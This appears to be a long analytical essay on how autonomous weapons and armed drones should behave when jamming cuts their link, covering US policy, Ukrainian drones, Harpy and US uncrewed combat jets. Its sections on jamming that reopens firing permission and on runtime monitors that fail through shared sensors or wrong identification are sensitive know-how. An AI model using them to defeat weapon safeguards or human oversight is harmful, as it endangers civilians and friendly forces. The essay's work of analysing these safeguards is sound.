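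In 2012 the directive's self-defence exemptions covered only bases and vehicles with people aboard. The 2023 text added one for defending uncrewed vehicles, but it requires operator supervision, which a lost link removes. The definition of a supervised weapon requires that operators be able to intervene even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive lists both jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. A service could still argue that a weapon designed to be supervised counts as supervised when its link fails, because the definition refers to design, but that requirement makes the argument weak. An uncrewed jet meant to keep shooting at incoming missiles after it loses its link would therefore need senior approval.

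Without that approval, the jet can still manoeuvre. It can also jam the missile's radar, because the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force does not require supervision. Shooting back at the fighter that launched the missile would mean selecting a new target. The standing rules of engagement don't settle whether the jet may do so, since they give the right of self-defence to commanders and service members.

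Losing an uncrewed jet is much less serious than losing a crew, which makes a strict rule easier to accept here. But the jet may be protecting a crewed aircraft, and a force that loses many jets this way will soon have fewer left for that job. DeSon (2014), in *Automating the right stuff?*, warned more generally that trying to guarantee that a robot pilot complies with the law of war could restrict commanders so much that the aircraft no longer suited the mission.

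### How permission should return

Jamming often makes a link fail and recover repeatedly, which is more complicated than a link that fails once and stays down. The directive has no rule on when a weapon may regain a permission it has lost. In August 2026 Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed such a rule in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Under his rule, a weapon's permissions would shrink at once when the evidence behind them fails, and expand again only slowly.

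Oktenli's example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it waits for a target. The munition loses its data link and satellite navigation and correctly stops short of an attack. Then it receives one clean position update, or the link returns for a moment. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, the munition immediately regains full permission to attack. Oktenli calls repeated switching like this "permission flapping". Engineers have long dealt with a similar problem in thermostats, which would constantly switch a heater on and off if both thresholds were the same temperature.

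If an enemy jams the link for 3 seconds in every 15, software that restores permission to fire after one clean signal will do so in every cycle, and the weapon will be permitted to fire almost 80 per cent of the time. Software that requires 20 seconds of uninterrupted valid evidence will never restore permission, because the jamming resets the count after 12 seconds.

More generally, let *T* be the time from the start of one burst to the start of the next, *d* the length of a burst and *h* the time for which the evidence must stay valid. In each cycle the weapon has permission for

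*T* − *d* − *h*

seconds, or not at all if the result is zero or less.

| Jamming | One clean signal restores permission | 20 seconds of valid evidence restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds in every 15 | Open about 80 per cent of the time | Never open |
| 3 seconds in every 60 | Open about 95 per cent of the time | Open about 62 per cent of the time |
| Continuous | Never open | Never open |

The fast rule is dangerous because it lets the enemy influence when the weapon may fire. The enemy could stop jamming when a decoy is in view, or when friendly forces are where the weapon last detected its target.

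Oktenli does not want the same waiting time for every weapon. A short-range defence against a massed attack might need to recover much faster than a munition flying near civilians. He asks instead for a common process:

1. Designers state what must be true for each action, such as navigating, tracking, recommending an attack or carrying one out.
2. A failed condition removes the permission at once. To restore it, the weapon needs evidence that lasts, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination of these.
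3. The software ties each restored permission to the evidence behind it. If the target track, navigation data or software version changes before the shot, the permission lapses.
4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself, with pulsed jamming for example, and plot what the weapon may do from moment to moment.

The directive already contains some of this. Testers must examine how a weapon behaves in each new "operating state", and they may have to retest the whole system if the way it moves between states changes. Oktenli would also have testers measure permission over time. He offers no trials of his own, so the number of targets that would be missed under his proposal is unknown.

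### Jamming to create a safe zone

If a weapon loses permission to attack when its information gets worse, an enemy can protect itself by jamming continuously. Software that refuses by default has this weakness too. Oktenli replies that keeping full permission would not defeat the jamming, because it would only allow the weapon to act on poor information. He suggests that designers decide in advance what the weapon may still do, such as keep flying, follow the target, relay data or return to a set area. It might also keep permission to attack certain targets that several independent onboard sensors can recognise without outside help.

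This only partly answers the objection. A jet that follows a bomber without permission to fire is useful if another aircraft can shoot, but otherwise the bomber gets through. The weapon's own sensors help most with targets that look like nothing else in the area, such as a particular type of radar, and least with a fighter model that both sides fly.

A slow recovery rule also lets the enemy create the safe zone with less jamming. He has to jam almost continuously under the rule that needs one clean signal, but under the 20-second rule he needs only a three-second burst every 23 seconds, or 13 per cent of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, though he presents this as a reason for slow recovery.

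His second way of restoring permission could reduce this drawback. The operator could look at the current picture in each gap between bursts and approve the attack again without waiting for the 20 seconds to pass. The enemy would then gain much less from short bursts. But twelve seconds is little time for a person to check a target, and operators who must approve the same attack in every gap may stop checking.

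Slow recovery of permission to fire is therefore safest where friendly forces or civilians are nearby and a missed target does limited harm. For a weapon defending a crowded base against missiles, twenty seconds without permission could lead to more deaths than an occasional wrong shot.

### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also ordered a yearly review, so the rules could soon change much more often than they did between 2012 and 2023. It calls for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and that respect the chain of command, but it does not mention lost communications.

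Searches of public sources found no updated directive, though the Pentagon may have issued one. The department is preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The Pentagon had already revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine, which is the official guidance on how US forces choose what to attack, is unclassified but not public, and outsiders know about it from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as having a "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It also discusses future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the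 joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and recognises "serious moral and legal dilemmas". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tool they use. Bloomberg reports that the doctrine calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

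Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". These statements may be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But they go further than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons if the right officials approve them. They are also hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless "AI technologies" excludes older software that follows fixed rules. How much the first statement promises also depends on who decides which decisions are "critical".

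### The dispute over definitions

The order to rewrite the directive brought its definitions into a wider political argument. In June, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as a relatively obscure document now at the centre of a debate in Washington. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had taken coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in February and March. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

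The directive does not define a "fully autonomous" weapon, so the parties to a contract banning such weapons could disagree about which ones it prohibits. The ban might cover only weapons that no human can stop, or it might also cover a battery like Patriot, whose operators can stop a shot but need not approve it.

Responding to disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, Tan (2026) argued on 24 July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that the definitions should be updated rather than replaced. The directive's text gives some support to keeping the basic distinction. An investigator can usually tell from a weapon's records whether a human selected the target, and the answer settles the first two lost-link cases fairly clearly.

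The word "select" is less clear when software proposes the targets. In 2012 the directive defined target selection as determining that a target "is to be engaged". The 2023 text defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, but also lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify "potential targets" if the operator keeps control of the decision to select them. If software labels a track hostile and an operator approves the attack two seconds later, the weapon formally counts as semi-autonomous. The directive requires a readable display and trained operators, but it sets no minimum time for the decision and does not require the operator to have any evidence besides the label.

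## Drones and loitering munitions that lose their link

Armed forces already use uncrewed weapons that lose their link in combat, and a few that need no link. When the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper or its predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator, loses contact with its pilot, it is meant to fly a stored route. If they lose their link, many Ukrainian attack drones continue towards the target their pilot chose, using terminal guidance, software that steers the last part of an attack. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches an area for enemy radars and attacks any it finds without further human input.

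| Weapon | Rule in force without a link | What the weapon stores | Change it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper or Predator | Fly the route and do not fire | Waypoints and heights | Authorities have closed the airspace ahead |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Finish the attack on the marked target | An image of the target | The commander has cancelled the attack |
| Harpy | Attack any radar of a listed type inside the area until time runs out | Radar signals, area and time limit | Friendly troops have captured the radar, or a ceasefire has begun |

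### The stored route of a Reaper

The Air Force uses the term "emergency mission" for the stored route a drone flies after losing its link. Nobody can launch the drone's missiles during this flight, because a crew member on the ground has to release each one. This is stricter than "weapons hold", which still allows self-defence.

The rule against firing is simple, but the emergency route a drone follows after losing its link can fail. In January 2016, a fault in a Predator's flight software probably corrupted its emergency mission. According to U.S. Air Force investigators, the aircraft headed for the wrong waypoint at the wrong height after the link dropped, and descended until it hit the ground. Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019) reports that another Predator, flying from Incirlik in Turkey in August 2017, never tried to fly its emergency mission.

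Two weeks later, a third Predator lost its link about a minute after a new crew took over. The crew asked radar controllers and a fighter to look for it along its emergency route, but nobody found it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM*. Some of these aircraft are armed. A Predator carrying a Hellfire missile over Afghanistan lost the link that sent data back to its crew and presumably crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of July 2011.

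Accident reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often the route works. In December 2014, a Reaper's generator failed and its crew used the route deliberately, programming a path to another ground station and then switching off the satellite link to save the battery. U.S. Air Force investigators found that a second crew gained control, but by then the battery was too low for a safe landing and they had to ditch the aircraft in the mountains.

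The right response to a lost link also depends on when the link drops. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Weak Link* describes a remotely piloted aircraft that lost its signal while rolling along the runway and tried to take off by itself. At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, a Reaper lost its uplink as it touched down and automatically climbed away for another approach. It stalled four seconds after the link came back and crashed on the runway. U.S. Air Force investigators blamed the lost link and the crew, who had not followed the go-around procedure or checked their throttle and pitch settings. Regaining control can therefore be as dangerous as losing it, and the same is true of regaining permission to fire.

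The main drawback of the stored route in combat is that losing the link ends the attack. An air force can accept this if its links seldom fail and another aircraft can take over. In Ukraine, jamming is so common that the same rule would make a large share of attacks fail.

### Jamming and the spread of terminal guidance

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera. Jamming the radio signal cuts off the video, the controls or both. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official said that most FPV units' hit rates had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, mainly because of jamming, and that new pilots' rates could be as low as 10 per cent. These figures come from Euromaidan Press' *Reuters*, a summary of the news agency's report. By March 2025 jamming was reportedly stopping at least half of all FPVs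 before they reached a target (Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, 2025).

Terminal guidance lets the pilot mark a target while the link still works. The software then compares each new camera picture with the stored image and steers towards the match. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes combat footage in which the drone loses its signal several times on the way. The pilot's screen then shows that the drone is waiting for him to confirm a target. Once the drone locks on, the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and it needs no further input from the pilot.

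The technology spread quickly after a slow start. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither side was using such drones at scale.

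A year later, the journalist David Axe described widespread use of AI drones in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). He dates the first large-scale use on FPVs to 2025. Larger fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, and from that spring they repeatedly struck Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January. It gave no starting number, so the number of strikes is unknown.

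### What the hit rates measure

The official quoted in 2024 predicted that AI guidance would raise FPV hit rates to about 80 per cent. Developers were claiming that figure by March 2025. The same month, CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raised hit rates from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, many of whom had an interest in a high figure. It also notes that precision was not very high and that Ukrainian forces expected drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point. A drone that lands three metres from a truck might count as a hit by that standard and a miss by another. CSIS adds that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. This adds little independent support because it roughly follows from the two hit rates, since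 a unit with a 12 per cent hit rate needs about eight drones for each hit.

Jamming alone can explain the gain only if it was extremely effective. Let *h* be the hit rate with jamming and *q* the rate without it. If jamming stops a share *j* of the drones and the rest hit as often as they would have anyway, then

*h* = (1 − *j*) × *q*

If *h* is 15 per cent and *q* is 75 per cent, the midpoints of CSIS's ranges, jamming must have stopped 80 per cent of the drones to account for the whole gain. If it stopped only half, removing it would raise the hit rate from 15 to 30 per cent, and the rest of the gain would have to come from steadier steering, easier targets or a looser definition of a hit. Steadier steering is plausible, because CSIS found that the software also reduces the skill a pilot needs.

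The official's figures are more consistent with each other. If jamming was stopping half of the drones, software that defeated all of it would double a hit rate of 40 per cent, the middle of his range for most units, to 80 per cent. That is close to a ceiling, because a force would reach it only if the software never failed. The improvement over his baseline is about twofold, while CSIS's figures imply about fivefold.

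In the best-described test, held in 2026, the Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed defence innovation cluster, gave seven companies the same task. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) quotes Brave1 as calling it the first trial on this scale to use a single scenario.

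Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts. This pass mark gives only a range for the overall hit rate. If every company made all three attempts, the drones scored between 12 and 19 hits out of 21, or 57 to 90 per cent. That range includes CSIS's figures and much lower ones. The ministry's account mentions no jamming, decoys or other vehicles, any of which could make the task harder. The trial therefore tested whether the software could follow a vehicle but did not show whether it could tell the right vehicle from the wrong one.

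### Failures to hold or recognise a target

A drone with terminal guidance stays on the target its pilot chose only while its software keeps tracking the same object. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War cites this as one of several reported glitches in the Lancet's automatic lock. The error only wasted a munition here, but it could have sent the Lancet into a house or an ambulance.

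A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw" in May 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War, he said that it normally worked on long-range fixed-wing drones but struggled on the quadcopters used at the front. The quadcopters had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Pilots also often failed to get them close enough to lock on. Another manufacturer said that the Russians placed jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, so a drone could lose its link soon after launch, before the pilot had a target to mark.

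The 2026 trial suggests that engineers have since made real progress on moving targets and on recognition at 500 metres. But it was a procurement test, and combat reports remain mixed. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) quotes people in the industry who say the software often still needs improvement. The commander of a National Guard drone unit also described mixed results from field tests in early 2025. A Forbes report from the same period judged human pilots still superior.

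Hunder's article also quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex, who said he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 km away without the software. He said the system has a "memory bank" of cars, motorcycles and other objects, and if he sets a rough mark during the approach, the software adjusts it to the nearby vehicle. This helps when the picture is poor and the link is failing. But if two vehicles are close to his rough mark, the software may choose which one to hit, and he may have no link left to correct that choice.

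### Weapons that attack a class of targets

Harpy is an autonomous weapon in US terms. Its operators assign an area and a kind of target rather than a particular target, and the munition finds and attacks targets itself. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fully autonomous" in *HARPY* (2025) and says elsewhere that operators can launch it without knowing where the target is. According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, the munition patrols its area and attacks any hostile radar switched on nearby. A force can also use it for a limited time to support a particular strike.

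The rule works because few other objects give off a signal like a radar's, so a receiver can classify a radar more reliably than a camera can tell a military truck from a civilian one. But the signal identifies only the type of radar, just as an engine signature identifies an F-14 but not its owner. Russia and Ukraine have both used S-300 air-defence systems. A munition with that radar on its list would need the area boundary to keep it away from friendly ones, and the boundary would be out of date as soon as a friendly battery moved inside it. The signal also doesn't show whether the enemy has parked the radar beside a hospital.

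IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" for Harpy in its brochure but gives no number of launches, hits or mistakes. Hits would also measure only part of its value, because enemy crews who keep their radars off for fear of an attack cannot use them to guide missiles. The smaller Mini Harpy can strike targets that emit no signal. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* reports that it combines radar homing with a camera. IAI offers it with both a fully autonomous mode and one that keeps a human in the loop, so a buyer could operate the same munition under two very different rules of engagement.

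Camera-guided drones have begun to work in a similar way. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert reported in May 2025 that Russia was testing a drone that detects, classifies and selects its own targets and can strike without an operator's approval. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in groups of two to six. These reports came from Russia's opponent in the war, and the institute is cautious about how autonomous the drone really is.

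*How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) cites the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of drones that navigate by comparing the ground with satellite images, then look for military equipment at the end of the flight. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said an operator might guide a drone to the target's area, and the drone would then search for the target alone if the link failed. He warned that an error during a 200 km flight could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

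Ukraine's stated policy is that a human decides on every strike. This is clear enough for an FPV drone that has locked on to one tank, but less clear for a drone sent to look for equipment along a road, because the person who sent it may not have seen the target. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, so the policy does not settle whether deciding on the mission counts as deciding on the strike.

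### How quickly a human choice goes stale

The case for finishing an attack is strongest for short flights. Over a short flight, the drone is like an artillery shell, which can't be recalled after firing and isn't thought to make a decision. Stopping the attack is not always safer, since a jammed drone may fall with its explosives wherever it is. If the software works, the drone will probably do less harm by hitting the vehicle that its pilot examined.

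However, the pilot approved the attack based on what he saw at the time. Afterwards, a soldier may surrender, a civilian may walk up to the vehicle, or a commander may learn that its crew are friendly. The pilot can still turn the drone away if the link is working. If the link is lost, the software can confirm that the target still looks like the stored image, but not that the pilot would still attack it.

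How much this matters depends mainly on how long the software flies the drone. It usually flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, a summary of the CSIS study. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. In that time, a civilian walking at 1.5 metres per second could get 30 metres closer to the target.

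Suppose that reasons to cancel an attack arise at random, on average once every *m* minutes. The chance that at least one has arisen after *t* minutes is

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

The following illustration sets *m* at 120 minutes for every weapon.

| Flight without a link | Time | Chance of a reason to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| FPV, last 500 metres at 25 metres per second | 20 seconds | 0.3 per cent |
| Long-range drone, last 100 km at 150 km/h | 40 minutes | 28 per cent |
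| Munition searching an area | 2 hours | 63 per cent |

The real value of *m* must vary widely, from short for a vehicle on a busy street to long for a radar in an empty desert. A choice made 20 seconds ago is nearly always still good unless the street is very busy, but one made two hours ago may easily not be. The argument that the machine is only carrying out a human decision therefore becomes weaker as software takes over more of the flight.

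Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that lost communications are both the strongest military argument for autonomy and the clearest argument against it, because nobody can recall the weapon. The group wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might help a person reject a bad recommendation, but it would not stop an attack that was right when approved and wrong forty minutes later. Preventing that requires a limit on how long the approval lasts.

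An expiry time would handle the long flights better, but it would limit how far drones could attack under jamming. If approval lapsed after 20 minutes without a link, a long-range drone flying at 150 km/h could not attack anything more than 50 km beyond the point where jamming began. That might rule out much of the recent Ukrainian campaign against supply convoys. A commander could allow more time for a target such as a radar or an ammunition train, and less where civilians use the same roads.

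Russia and Ukraine both turned to drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. The pilot can still call off the attack just before impact, as long as the cable holds. The Institute for the Study of War describes these drones as a simpler alternative to machine vision that both sides scaled up while that technology matured. The argument that jamming leaves no choice but terminal guidance is weak where a cable can reach the target.

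The risk is also smaller when the target has no people aboard. Ukraine uses interceptor drones against Shahed attack drones, and UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* describes one in which the operator selects the target and the software completes the interception. A Shahed has no crew who could surrender, and it may kill someone if it is not stopped. The main danger is that the operator has selected a friendly aircraft by mistake, because nobody can correct the error once the link fails.

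For attacks on the ground, units decide when to use automatic guidance, according to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*. They could also measure how quickly a decision to attack becomes outdated. Pilots who still have a link after the drone locks on can break off the attack, and a unit could record how often they do so and how many seconds after lock-on. None of the published hit rates includes such a count.

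## Collaborative combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force wants a person to decide on every shot from its new uncrewed jets, much as Ukraine does with its strike drones. These collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) will carry extra missiles and sensors for crewed fighters. Their main task is air combat, where a target can travel several kilometres between the pilot's order and the launch, and friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace.

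General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, builds the YFQ-42A Vengeance, which began flight tests in August 2025. Anduril, a newer defence company, builds the YFQ-44A Fury, which began them in October. According to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), the Air Force cleared both for production in June 2026, a month after the Vengeance resumed flying following a crash in the California desert. An officer in charge of the programme said each aircraft costs about a third as much as an F-35A, or roughly $28 million. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants 500 of them ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 in all.

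### Mission software separate from the airframe

The company that builds a CCA does not have to write its mission software. The Air Force owns a standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which defines how mission software and aircraft exchange data. Software from any supplier should work on any aircraft if both follow the standard. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes flight tests of Collins Aerospace software on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI software on the YFQ-44. In February 2026, a Fury switched in mid-flight from Shield AI's Hivemind to Anduril's own Lattice, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026).

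The Air Force did not mention weapons rules when it announced the architecture, but the design affects where engineers could put them. If each supplier wrote the rules into its own mission software, switching software in flight might change how a Fury applied them. One supplier's software might treat a missing report on friendly aircraft as meaning that none were nearby, while another's might hold fire. A separate program on the aircraft that checked every shot would apply the same rules whichever supplier's software was in use.

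Open Arsenal's page on the standard, *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, explains that engineers can update the AI pilot without changing the safety-critical flight software. The separate program could sit with the flight software, which changes less often. Because rules of engagement can change daily, the program would then need fixed logic, with settings that staff could reload before each mission.

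The standard also allows the Air Force to send new behaviour to the whole fleet at once. This would help it correct a bad rule quickly, but a mistake in an update could reach 500 aircraft on the same day.

### The missile firings of 2026

On 15 July 2026 the Air Force announced that a Fury had fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile for use beyond visual range. It was the first air-to-air missile launched from an American CCA. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Anduril's account, in which the aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base, the Lattice software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired.

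The target was "digital", meaning it existed only as data. An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that the missile was inert, which presumably means it had a working motor but no live warhead. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target", but declined to give details. A digital target returns no radar echo, so the missile was probably following simulated positions.

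New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire. It also states that the aircraft sought out the target, which goes further than Anduril's account. No radar could have found this target in the sky, and software that "ingested" a track may have received it from elsewhere.

In November a Vengeance fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*, reports that the target was again digital. The missile came from a bay inside the aircraft, whereas the Fury carries its missiles under the wings. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, explains that an internal bay helps a stealthy aircraft keep a small radar signature when it is near the enemy. He also quotes the Air Force on earlier flights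 with inert missiles, which checked the data link to the weapon and whether the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely.

Between the two firings, an F-22 pilot commanded a Fury from the cockpit. The pilot gave high-level directives, and the Fury's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force did not name the software's supplier, according to The Vanguard USA's *F-22 pilot directs Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA in flight test*. The advance was in autonomy more than in the number of drones per pilot, since F-16 and F-15E pilots had each controlled two smaller XQ-58A drones in a training scenario the year before (Hodges, 2025, *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*).

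| Test in 2026 | Person | Aircraft's software | Missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fury, July | Ordered an attack on a track | Received the track and fired | Flew at a digital target |
| Fury with an F-22, October | Gave directives from the cockpit | Chose and flew the manoeuvres | No launch reported |
| Vengeance, November | Part in the shot not described by General Atomics | Released the missile from the bay | Flew at a digital target |

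The July firing tested the authority condition of an engagement rule, because the aircraft had to receive a human order and act on it. It hardly tested the identity condition, because the target was digital and the testers chose its identity.

Turkey and Australia had already fired at real aircraft. In December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma drone launched two Turkish-made Gökdoğan missiles, one of them at a target drone. Later that month the Royal Australian Air Force and Boeing fired an AIM-120 from an MQ-28 Ghost Bat and hit a jet-powered Phoenix target drone. These were harder tests of the sensors and missiles because the targets were solid objects moving through the air. They were little better as tests of identification, because everyone involved knew the drone was the target. Trevithick describes each firing only briefly and does not say what the operators decided.

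### Two statements about autonomy

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) contains two statements that seem to conflict. It says that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon. It also quotes General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most critical weapons programmes, as saying the tests showed that CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

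Both can be true if a person decides whom to attack and the software carries out the attack. After a pilot orders an attack on one track, the software could fly to a firing position, prepare the missile, wait for a good shot and launch. Under Directive 3000.09, such an aircraft is a semi-autonomous weapon, even though the software chooses the moment to fire.

How much the software decides depends on the width of the order.

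| Pilot's order | Left to the software | Class under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at this track now | The mechanics of the launch | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack this track within three minutes, inside this area | When and from where to fire | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack these four aircraft | Also the order of attack, and whether a newcomer belongs to the group | Semi-autonomous, if the group stays distinct |
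| Attack any enemy fighter in this area for twenty minutes | Also which aircraft to attack | Autonomous |

A pilot also defines the parameters that make up the widest order, so White's phrase alone would allow it. The Air Force's other statement excludes it only if "the decision to release" means a decision about a particular target. That is the natural reading, and the July test fits it. But the Air Force did not define the phrase, so an official could argue that a pilot who opened an area for twenty minutes had decided on every release there during that time.

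### What the parameters would have to contain

The time between the order and the missile's arrival determines how much the parameters must cover. Suppose a pilot orders an attack when the target is 80 km from the CCA, the software sets the launch range at 40 km, and the aircraft approach each other at 500 metres per second. The launch comes 80 seconds after the order. If the missile closes on the target at 1,000 metres per second, it arrives 40 seconds later, two minutes after the pilot's order.

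A friendly fighter and the target, approaching each other at 16 nautical miles a minute, could come 32 nautical miles closer in two minutes. If the rules forbid a shot with a friendly aircraft within 10 nautical miles of the target, the pilot could be sure at the start of those two minutes that none would come that close only if the nearest friendly aircraft was at least 42 nautical miles from the target. That would seldom be the case in a large battle. If the software received a fresh report just before launch, it would need a separation of only about 21 nautical miles, because only the missile's 40 seconds of flight would remain.

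The Air Force has not published the parameters in its statements on the firings. Parameters that left the choice of target to the pilot would need to include at least the following.

| Parameter | Example | Error it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One track that the radar has followed without a break | An attack on a different aircraft |
| Identification | The hostile declaration, with its source and time | Reliance on a copied or outdated label |
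| Friendly aircraft | None within 10 nautical miles, on a report that has not expired | A shot into a mixed fight |
| Place and time | An area on the map and a three-minute limit | A shot across a border or after the situation has changed |
| Weapons | One missile, and a new order for another | One mistake repeated several times |
| Lost link | Break off, or finish the ordered attack | A response that nobody chose |

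A fighter pilot could not type in such a list during combat, so planners would probably set most of it before take-off, leaving the pilot to choose the target and confirm the attack. The phrase "pilot-defined" would then describe only part of the list, and a pilot might approve an attack without remembering every default setting.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers can't test a learned agent in every situation it may meet, but they can test a small program that checks a few measurements. Runtime assurance therefore uses independent monitors to watch the autonomy software in flight and keep it within limits that engineers have already validated. When necessary, the monitors switch the aircraft to a fallback mode or return control to a human, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026). Shield AI uses several such monitors with Hivemind and aligns them with an industry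 standard, ASTM F3269-21.

Consider a monitor that keeps a jet inside its assigned area. It reads the jet's position, speed and heading and calculates whether there is still room to turn. At a speed *v* and a sideways acceleration *a*, the turn has a radius of

*r* = *v*² / *a*

At 250 metres per second, an aircraft turning with a lateral acceleration of 30 metres per second squared has a turn radius of about 2.1 km. If the agent flies straight at the boundary, the monitor must take over at least that far from it, plus a margin for delay. The monitor can leave every other choice to the agent.

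The protection depends on the monitors being independent. If the agent and the monitor use the same navigation receiver, one false position will cause errors in both, and adding a second monitor that uses that receiver would not help. In 1994, one planning failure similarly disabled several safeguards.

Limits on weapons use are harder to monitor than limits on flight.

| | Flight safety | Weapons use |
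|---|---|---|
| Typical limit | Stay in the area and away from other aircraft | Fire only at an identified enemy, on a human order |
| Information needed | Positions, speeds and headings | Identity, authority and the positions of friendly aircraft |
| Fallback | Turn away or fly a safe route | Hold fire |
| Cost of a needless intervention | Lost time or a worse position | An enemy who escapes or attacks |

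A weapons monitor could check that a valid order exists, that it has not expired and that the target is inside the area. But, like Arkin's governor, it would approve a shot at the wrong target if it received a wrong identification. The Lieber Institute describes Shield AI's monitors as enforcing "safe operational envelopes" but does not say that they check a target's identity. Good flight-test results for the monitors would therefore be weak evidence about the risk of friendly fire.

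The two kinds of limit can also interfere with each other. A flight monitor that turned the jet away from a boundary might make its radar lose a target just before launch. If the jet then turned back and found an aircraft in roughly the same place, the weapons monitor would have to treat the track as new, and the pilot could lose the chance to fire.

### An unexpected turn

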